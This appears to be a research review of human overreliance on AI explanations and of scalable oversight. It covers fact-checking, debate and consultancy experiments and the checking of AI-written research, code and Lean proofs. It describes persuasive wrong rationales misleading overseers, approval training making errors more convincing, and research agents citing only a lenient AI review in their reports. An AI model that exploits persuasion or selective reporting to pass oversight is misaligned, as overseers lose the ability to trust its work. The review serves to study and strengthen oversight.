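Crowd workers earn more per hour if they hurry, and they usually know little about the subject. Both facts probably make them accept more wrong advice than a careful professional would. In the 2026 meta-analysis, crowd workers gained less from AI help than other participants, although the 2024 analysis found no significant difference. It is less clear how using crowd workers biases the measured effect of explanations, because someone in a hurry may skip an explanation that would have helped or misled them. Explanations also misled the medical students in Wuhan, so the harm isn't limited to crowd workers.

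The bonuses in the maze experiments suggest that low stakes also inflate overreliance. Professionals usually have more at stake than participants in an experiment, but they may have less time for each case, so we can't assume that they check the AI's recommendations more.

Frequent errors probably bias the results the other way. The AI was wrong in 16% of the review tasks and in half the cases in several later experiments, partly because researchers need enough errors to study. People who often see the AI make mistakes have reason to be wary of it, especially if they get feedback. Someone who uses a more accurate AI at work will see fewer mistakes and may stop looking for them. The experiments may therefore understate the chance that a person accepts a given error.

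People could still accept fewer errors in total at work. If an AI is wrong in 25 of 100 cases and people accept half of its errors, they accept 12.5 errors. If it is wrong in 2 of 100 cases and people accept 90% of its errors, they accept 1.8. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the errors are. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that relatively rare errors in radiology and bail decisions can be extremely harmful, so it may be worth keeping a person involved to catch them even when the AI is more accurate on average.

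## What happens when people use AI explanations to check other AI output?

In most of the experiments so far, people answered a question or made a decision with an AI's advice. People who evaluate language models instead judge work that an AI has already done, and a second AI may advise them. Developers train models partly on such judgements, so if a person approves a mistake, training may reward the model for making it. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to keep these judgements accurate even when the model knows more than the person.

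### Fact-checking sentences from Gemini

The most detailed experiment of this kind is the Google DeepMind fact-checking study. Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict counted as the correct answer. Crowd workers then tried to reach the same verdict by searching the web.

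The AI assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to imitate human fact-checkers. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, and picked out quotations from the pages it found (the evidence). It then explained whether the evidence supported each claim (the reasoning) and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the most common verdict. The assistant's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict.

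The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Crowd workers without assistance were right on 75.1%, and the majority vote among several workers was right on 80.6%. But the AI was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, compared with 71.3% for the workers' majority vote.

This suggests dividing the work, with people judging the 280 uncertain sentences and the AI judging the rest. Together they judged 89.3% of all the sentences correctly. People were 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI on the sentences they judged, but these were only about 15% of the total, so overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points. This gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on.

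### Evidence with and without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the assistant could improve people's judgements of the uncertain sentences. The assistant was less accurate on these sentences than the people using it, so it could easily have made their judgements worse. They compared ten groups of about 72 people. One group had no assistance, eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, and one saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. Everyone with assistance saw warnings that it could be misleading.

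These are the average accuracies of individual people on the 280 uncertain sentences. The researchers published some results only as log-odds, so the figures marked "about" are conversions.

| Shown to the person | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict and confidence score | Significantly higher than with no assistance | about 53% |
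| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 43% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence score | 84% | about 46% |

(The 71.3% in the first row happens to equal the earlier majority-vote figure, but it measures something else.)

Showing people the AI's reasoning along with its verdicts helped them most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, so people who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdicts were right 69.8% of the time overall, compared with 67.3% for people without assistance. That difference could be due to chance.

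Evidence-only assistance, which shows the sources the AI found without its reasoning or verdict, was the only kind that significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. It raised accuracy when the AI was right and did not detectably lower it when the AI was wrong. People who saw the same evidence with the AI's reasoning and verdicts did about 21 points worse on the sentences the AI got wrong. These results agree with Kim and colleagues' finding that sources made people rely less on wrong answers.

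It is less clear which part of the output did the harm. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only a verdict, or reasoning without verdicts, did not do significantly worse than people without assistance. Jain and colleagues conclude that people over-rely on a verdict when it comes with support, such as reasoning or a confidence score. But accuracy in the groups without significant harm ranged from about 53% to 57%. People who saw a verdict with a confidence score did significantly worse than people without assistance, yet their accuracy was almost the same as the lowest of these, so a verdict alone may also mislead people.

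People took longer with every kind of assistance than without any, and evidence alone slowed them more than several of the other kinds, so its benefit did not come from saving effort. In the earlier inequality, evidence probably raised *d*, the chance of finding an error, without lowering *c*, the effort of checking. It may have done this by supplying quotations that people wouldn't have found alone. Search results without selected quotations made no detectable difference, although the difference between search results and evidence was not significant either.

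The AI can also find the right pages but draw the wrong conclusion from them, and a person who sees only the quotations avoids that mistake. If the AI finds the wrong pages, hiding the verdict doesn't help. The researchers recorded whether the final verdict was right but not whether the evidence was, so their results can't separate these two kinds of error.

### Combining evidence with the division of work

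In a further experiment, 264 people judged uncertain sentences with assistance that showed only evidence. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. When the AI judged the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when people judged the uncertain sentences without assistance.

Few experiments have achieved complementary performance like this on a realistic task where the AI is usually better than people. The division of work was essential, because when people judged every sentence, they were less accurate than the AI alone, even with assistance.

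The evidence probably doesn't explain all of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The unassisted judgements came from the first wave of the study, while the assisted ones came from a later experiment that earlier participants could join. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed.

### What practice and bonuses changed

A third wave drew on the same pool of workers, who by then had more experience of fact-checking.

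| | Earlier waves | Third wave |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted people, all sentences | 75.1% | 82.7% |
| Unassisted people, uncertain sentences | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| AI plus unassisted people's majority vote | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| AI plus evidence-assisted people's majority vote | 91.3% | 90.5% |

Practised people no longer benefited from evidence-only assistance, possibly because they had learned to find good sources themselves. The group may also have improved because less accurate people stopped taking part, so learning may not explain all of the improvement. When practised people saw the assistant's complete output, including its confidence score, their accuracy on the uncertain sentences fell from 74.1% to 70.0%.

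Offering a bonus didn't prevent overreliance either. The researchers offered some people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their judgements were right. Among people working without assistance, accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong was 67.1% with the offer and 61.4% without it. But people with the same offer who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts were right on only about 40% of those sentences. A larger bonus did reduce overreliance in the maze experiments, where following the path always exposed a mistake. In this task, people may spend the extra effort reading the AI's reasoning, which is persuasive whether or not it is right.

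### When the adviser has to defend an assigned answer

The DeepMind assistant was meant to reach the right verdict, but other researchers have tested advisers that argue for whichever answer they are assigned. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced this design under the name "consultancy". A single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, and a less informed person questions the adviser and then decides. The design is meant to represent a worst case of training on human feedback. Someone who accepts every answer scores 50%, so people can do better only by using their own knowledge or by telling good arguments from bad ones.

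Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read. The adviser, GPT-4 Turbo, had the full story and could quote from it, and software marked which quotations were genuine. People were right 60% of the time with no adviser and 78% with one. (They reached 88% when two AIs argued for opposite answers.) So people can learn from an adviser that is wrong half the time, at least when it has to quote from a text and they know the quotations are real.

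Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of making advisers more persuasive. They had the model write several arguments, used a second model to pick the one most likely to win approval, and showed it to an AI judge. As they chose from more arguments, wrong answers became more persuasive relative to right ones, and the judge became less accurate. Training a model on human approval can also make its wrong answers more convincing.

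In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) let an AI adviser choose which answer to defend, as it would in ordinary use. The judges, weaker AI models standing in for people, were equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Because the judges were not people, this is only indirect evidence about how people respond.

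#### Newer experiments with people

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people's judgements of claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged whether a claim was true, questioned a GPT-4o adviser over three rounds, and judged it again. The researchers published results separately for advisers that agreed and disagreed with the person's first answer. Combining these gives the following:

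| GPT-4o's assigned answer | Sessions | People right before | People right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Wrong | 230 | 60.9% | 37.4% |
| All | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The adviser helped about as much when it was right as it hurt when it was wrong. People did show some judgement. When the adviser disagreed with their first answer, 75% switched if it was right, while 51% gave up a correct answer if it was wrong. People with mainstream views were more likely to be misled this way (61%) than sceptics (39%).

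Average accuracy stayed almost the same only because the adviser was wrong so often. If it had been right 75% of the time and people had responded the same way, their accuracy would have risen to about 72%. The adviser would then have seemed helpful, even though people would still have been right only 37% of the time when it was wrong, and would have scored higher by accepting every answer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a much newer adviser in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, and recruited roughly equal numbers of people who started with right and wrong beliefs about the topic. With a single adviser, people's accuracy did not detectably change (51.25% before, 48.75% after). Each person judged only one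 case, and the percentages are consistent with a group of 80, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

People gained from an adviser in Khan and colleagues' experiment but not in these two. The verified quotations are a likely reason, because they gave people facts they could rely on whichever side the adviser was on. The participants also differed, since Khan and colleagues trained their judges and kept only the better performers, 21 out of 30.

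### Looking things up after seeing the AI's answer

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the person in a consultancy experiment. The main difference is that real models are right more than half the time, which gives people a good reason to trust them.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban (an invented language). Each question came with an answer from GPT-4 and its reasoning. The researchers selected the questions so that 75% of these answers were right, and told the freelancers that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The freelancers then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, without other AI tools, and earned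 $17.50 per question.

Participants' final answers were right 74% of the time, one percentage point below what they would have scored by accepting every answer without doing any research. If everyone spent the suggested 20 minutes on each question, the research took about 1,700 hours in total.

Doing their own research also made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A detailed answer contains many claims to confirm, so someone who finds that three of them are true may become more confident in the conclusion even though the fourth is wrong.

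Half of the freelancers also received research suggestions from GPT-4, such as looking up the exact meaning of a particular Lojban word. The suggestions didn't help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, and in the first wave they did slightly but significantly worse than people without them. The disadvantage disappeared in the second wave, when people could earn an extra $15 for each right answer and had more freedom over how long to spend. Part of the problem was the quality of the suggestions. Experts thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

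In the DeepMind study, evidence helped people who didn't see the AI's verdict. Here, people saw the verdict first, and the evidence they found mostly reinforced it. Seeing a verdict may change how people read the evidence that follows. But ten more people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they were right 73% of the time on average, no more often than the others, so avoiding the verdict didn't help by itself. Their scores varied much more, though. Two of the ten beat all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and another two scored 50% and 58%. The DeepMind assistant also found the evidence for people, which may matter more than hiding the verdict when the subject is unfamiliar.

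#### Questioning the AI

People might do better if they could question the model. In another of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the 75% the model scored alone. People who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers did no better overall, but did better on questions the model got wrong.

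In 72 of the transcribed conversations, someone reached the right answer even though the model had given the wrong one when asked directly beforehand. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by asking in several ways, or did both. These tactics would work less well on a newer model that contradicts itself less often.

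Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people who questioned a model did better than people or the model alone. On the factual questions, people who continued past one exchange were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have succeeded by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. This can make people with a model more accurate than either alone without anyone detecting an error, but it works less well as models come to know everything their users know.

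### Can AI critiques help people find errors?

An assistant could also point out flaws in an AI's work instead of arguing for a verdict. If the flaws are real, this should make checking easier, because the person knows where to look. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues proposed having models critique their own output. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues published results for CriticGPT, a model that looked for bugs in code written by language models. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

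CriticGPT also involved a tradeoff between thoroughness and accuracy, because a critic that reports more real flaws tends to report more flaws that don't exist. A critique is a recommendation that may be wrong, and a person who accepts a nonexistent flaw has relied too much on the critic.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some noted important problems that the AI had raised and the human reviewers had missed. One thought the AI reviews were very good on technical matters, but that human reviewers made points that require years of experience. These comments are evidence that AI critiques can contain useful criticism, but they don't measure how often a critique helps someone find an error they would otherwise miss.

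Reading the same AI critique may also make people's judgments too similar. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a conference submission after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers, who had written their own critiques, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The researchers are concerned that the critique anchored the four people, but it may have informed them all of the same real weaknesses. With only four people, the similarity could also reasonably be due to chance. Still, if several people are supposed to check an AI's work independently, giving them all the same critique could remove much of the benefit of having several.

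The way a tool presents AI output may also help people check it. *ExCritique* (2026) describes a visual interface for examining large numbers of AI-written explanations alongside automatic scores of their quality. In a controlled comparison, people found more faulty explanations with it than with a simpler tool, even in a short session.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of these errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If experts checked 1,000 ratings at the same rates, and 100 of the ratings were wrong, they would catch 44 errors, miss 56, and wrongly object to 90 correct ratings. About two-thirds of their objections would therefore be mistaken.

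## What do the results imply for people who oversee AI research?

None of the experiments described so far tested people who oversee AI research, so we have to infer how the results apply to them. These overseers accept, reject or correct research that an AI has done, such as a change to training code, an experiment, a paper or a mathematical proof.

A survey from the AI conference AAAI-26, which piloted AI-written reviews of submissions, comes closer. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 13.8% of respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of a paper, while 55.6% said it had not. That suggests little overreliance, but people don't always notice when advice has influenced them. A survey also can't show whether those who changed their minds were right to do so.

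### How closely do people check AI work now?

AI now produces more code than people have time to check. Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar change at a mid-sized software company, using 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) by 802 developers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of doubling their output with AI. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

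| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |

These shares and the growth in volume imply that reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number without any human comment roughly quadrupled.

It is less clear that more errors got through. Developers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and after an AI-written change they were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. A reviewer may also have read the code carefully before approving it without comment. But customers often find faults in product code when they use it, whereas a badly designed experiment can run without errors and still give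 a misleading result.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied the opposite situation, in which experts examined a small amount of output in depth. They took the research questions behind two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference. They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

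One agent looked for signs inside a model that the model's input data had changed. It tried six hand-designed statistics, found nothing, and concluded that no such signal was available. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

These reviewers caught the errors, but few overseers will be as well prepared. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions and already had their own answers. They also knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. The papers were also hard to read. One reviewer, David Africa, called the one he reviewed "dense and heavily hedged". The study doesn't show how the same experts would have judged equally weak research that was argued clearly and persuasively.

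### How does research differ from the experimental tasks?

Research differs from the experimental tasks on every term of the checking inequality, *q* × *d* × *L* > *c*, where *q* is the perceived chance of an error, *d* is the chance of finding it, *L* is the loss from missing it, and *c* is the time and effort checking takes.

| In AI research | Likely effect on overreliance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
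| The work is longer | Stronger | Checking costs more |
| The right answer comes late or never | Stronger | Overseers don't learn which errors they missed |
| The readers are experts | Weaker | They are more likely to find a flaw |
| Mistakes do more damage | Weaker | Overseers have more reason to check |
| The AI under review writes the explanation | Probably stronger | Training may favour explanations that win approval |

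Experts may never agree on the right answer. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. An overseer who approves a flawed result may therefore never find out, and so would lack the feedback that Bansal and colleagues thought had protected people in their book-review task.

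Expertise probably protects overseers less than one would hope, since bad advice misled even radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment. Researchers also work on questions that nobody has answered yet, so an expert, like the people who read ambiguous biographies, may have no answer of their own to compare with the AI's.

High stakes make people careful only if they think an error is reasonably likely and would feel the loss themselves. An overseer who has approved a hundred sound results in a row may put the chance of an error close to zero. They also may not feel the loss from a flawed result if the damage happens months later in someone else's project.

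The last row of the table is the least certain. Training research agents on overseers' approval could make their wrong answers more convincing. Selecting for persuasive arguments had this effect on Khan and colleagues' AI judge. But an AI that has made an ordinary mistake may reveal it in its explanation, as ChatGPT-5 perhaps did on the law school questions. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that their agents had hidden or misrepresented results to tell a better story. The agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when experiments failed.

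The risk therefore seems greatest where overseers approve many items quickly and seldom learn how those items turned out. The code reviewers fit this description better than the authors who graded two papers.

### What can an overseer check?

The work needed to check a research claim depends heavily on what comes with it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 problems, produced largely by an unreleased model. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Readers had to rely on the written argument for the other results.

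A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

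An AI can support a research claim with a written argument, a machine-checked proof, quotations from sources, or code for the overseer to run.

| Support | What the overseer does | Errors it can expose | Errors it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rationale | Follows the argument | Gaps and contradictions the reader recognises | False steps that sound right |
| Quoted sources | Opens each source and compares | Claims the source doesn't support | Relevant sources the AI left out |
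| Rerunnable code | Runs it and compares the results | Invented or mistaken numbers | An experiment that doesn't test the claim |
| Machine-checked proof | Runs the checker and reads the formal statement | Invalid steps | A formal statement that differs from the claim |

#### Written rationales

Checking a written rationale takes more skill than supplying one. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review. Even experts can check only a little. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

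The quality of the writing is no longer much help in judging research. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that reviewers used to treat a polished paper as a sign of months of work, which made sense when writing well took a lot of effort. Now that anyone can produce competent academic prose, he wants reviewers to mostly ignore the writing. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a literature review by a language model that seemed competent at first but had problems that only someone who knew the field could spot.

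Bad writing can also make overseers rely too little on AI. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told *Scientific American* that he would probably have deleted some of OpenAI's manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Some of those manuscripts may be correct. An overseer who rejects unreadable work without checking it avoids overreliance but risks discarding correct results.

#### Quoted sources

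A quotation lets an overseer confirm one claim quickly, but it can't show what the AI left out. The two papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study had 16 and 36 references, while the original papers on the same questions had 52 and 69. An overseer could open all 16 references, find that each one supported the text, and still not learn that important earlier work was missing. A short list may not be a fault in itself, but one reviewer complained that the paper he reviewed largely repeated existing research.

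#### Code that the overseer can rerun

Rerunning code is very good at catching numbers that the AI invented or miscopied. It takes little of a person's time, though it may take a lot of computing.

The agents supplied code to reproduce every result in the two rejected papers, including a single script that ran everything. Rerunning that code would not have exposed the main faults the reviewers found, which were hand-picked test cases, small datasets and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. The value of *d* is close to 1 for errors in the numbers but close to zero for errors in the design of an experiment. An overseer who sees the numbers match may become more confident in a conclusion that doesn't follow from them.

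#### Machine-checked proofs

Machine-checked proofs do the most to reduce the work of checking, and are the closest thing in research to the highlighted path through a maze. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results over 249 pages, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Someone who only wants to know whether the results are true can let the computer check the steps, but still has to read the formal statements and the definitions behind them to make sure they match OpenAI's claims.

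The formal statement can differ from the claim in words. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution, with a Lean proof, to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, so the result may stand. But the computer had not checked the written argument, so the code running without errors was not a reason to trust it.

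A similar dispute followed OpenAI's announcement that it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. A critic argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean code proves a weaker kind of existence, which the official description of the prize problem specifically excludes. If the critic is right, the proof is valid but the announcement was misleading. The critic writes in a later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, that the physicists who assessed this material mainly checked that the Lean code matched the claims made in words. That is the right thing for people to check, because Lean has already checked the steps of the proof.

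Most claims in AI research can't be formally proved. For example, nobody can prove in Lean that one training method will produce more honest models than another. People who oversee such work will mostly have rationales, sources and code, which leave more to their judgment than a proof does.

### When errors are rare

An overseer may see far fewer errors than people did in the experiments, which changes what explanations do to the total number of mistakes.

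Suppose an AI makes 1,000 research claims, of which 970 are sound and 30 are wrong, and written rationales raise overseers' acceptance rate for both kinds by 5 percentage points. Overseers then accept 48.5 more sound claims and 1.5 more wrong ones. The share of correct decisions rises by 4.7 points, although overseers have become no better at telling sound claims from wrong ones.

Leaving aside the time that rationales take or save, they do more harm than good if

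1.5 × cost of accepting a wrong claim > 48.5 × cost of rejecting a sound claim,

which means that accepting a wrong claim must cost more than about 32 times as much as rejecting a sound one. A wrong claim about which of two settings trains a model slightly faster probably doesn't. A wrong claim that a model has passed a safety test easily could, if rejecting a sound claim only means repeating the test.

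The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Extra sound claims accepted | Extra wrong claims accepted | Rationales do net harm if a wrong acceptance costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5 | 1.5 | 32 times a wrong rejection |
| Acceptance of wrong claims rises by 10 points | 48.5 | 3 | 16 times |
| Acceptance of sound claims rises by only 1 point | 9.7 | 1.5 | 6.5 times |
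| 160 claims are wrong instead of 30 | 42 | 8 | 5.3 times |

The third row may be the most realistic for a team that already approves nearly everything. If overseers accept 99% of sound claims without seeing a rationale, rationales can raise that rate by at most one percentage point, but acceptance of wrong claims may have room to rise much more.

Accepting a wrong claim also does more harm when later work builds on it. The sign error in OpenAI's release invalidated three manuscripts. If two more results rest on each wrong claim, accepting one may do about three times as much harm as the claim would alone.

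### What overseers can do

#### Judge before reading the rationale

Making people think first reduced overreliance in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment. An overseer can't repeat six days of research before reading the AI's account of it, but they can first write down which result would convince them and which would count against the claim. They can then judge the AI's evidence by that standard instead of one they picked up from its rationale.

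Answering before they saw the AI's recommendation did not fully protect the medical students in Wuhan from relying on it too much. A firm view can also lead an overseer to reject good work that used an unexpected method. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers may have preferred the reviewers' own approach to the agents'.

#### Look at the evidence before the verdict

In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, evidence alone helped people more than evidence with the AI's reasoning and verdict. The equivalent for an experiment is to show the overseer the question, the method and the results before the AI's conclusion. Someone who saw only that six hand-designed statistics had failed would probably conclude that those six don't work. They would then notice that the agent's much broader conclusion goes beyond the results.

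The benefit may not last, since practised fact-checkers in the same study gained nothing from it. In AI research, the evidence may also be too technical to interpret without commentary.

#### Plant known errors

An organisation can estimate how many errors its overseers miss by planting mistakes in some of the work and counting how many they catch. The errors they find in ordinary work don't show how many they missed. If three claims in a hundred are wrong, waiting for enough natural errors would also take too long, and many would never be discovered.

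Suppose that overseers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and find 9 real errors in the same batch. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 real errors, and the overseers missed about 6. But with only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%, so the overseers may have missed between about 3 and 14 real errors.

The organisation also has to count objections to sound work, since an overseer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. It can also attach rationales to a random half of the planted errors and a random half of the sound work. That would show whether rationales help or mislead its own overseers, which experiments on beer reviews can't establish.

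Planted errors have to resemble the real ones. Changing a sign or a number in a table is easy, but the faults in the two rejected papers were matters of judgement, such as picking convenient test cases, which are much harder to fake. Overseers who know about the test may also look harder. That is useful, but the measured rate then applies only as long as they expect planted errors. Someone must also remove every planted error before other work builds on it.

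#### Use AI reviewers, but not as independent witnesses

Another AI can point an overseer to possible flaws. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the AI reviews included many of the same problems that the human experts raised, but listed them among numerous minor ones. The agents treated all the criticisms as about equally important and mostly responded by adding caveats. A person who could tell which criticisms were fatal might have made better use of the same list.

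Several AI reviewers provide less assurance than the same number of human reviewers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. AI reviewers may therefore also miss the same problems.

AI criticism can be wrong too. A mathematician writing in Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?* asked GPT-5.6 Sol about OpenAI's manuscripts, and its response described at least one prominent result as a serious hallucination. A reader who can't follow the proof can't tell from this response whether the manuscript or the criticism is mistaken.

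### Could overseers manage without explanations?

Overseers often can't follow the work without an explanation. Few people could make sense of a folder of experiment logs or a proof written only in Lean. Even Kirgis and colleagues had to ask their agents to rewrite the papers because the first versions were inscrutable.

An explanation can describe what the AI did without arguing that its conclusion is correct. Overseers need to know which data the AI used, what it measured, which attempts failed and what the terms mean, and they can learn all of this before they see the conclusion. They can read the AI's argument later, when they have their own view to compare it with. If they still can't judge the work, a persuasive rationale won't enable them to, and they should ask for a different kind of support or a reviewer with more expertise.

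Even a plain description depends on what the AI includes. The two agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study sent drafts to several AI reviewing tools. One tool was much more lenient than the rest and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited that recommendation as important context in their final reports. The recommendation was genuine, but an overseer who saw it without the harsher reviews would have got the wrong impression. Evidence-only assistance doesn't prevent this, because the AI still selects the evidence.

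Overseers can reduce the problem by asking for every run, including the failures, and choosing at random which ones to examine. OpenAI's release of AI-generated math manuscripts shows why the failures matter. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, and that the published manuscripts cover 372 families of results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, readers can't tell how often it fails or whether its failed attempts look different from its successes.
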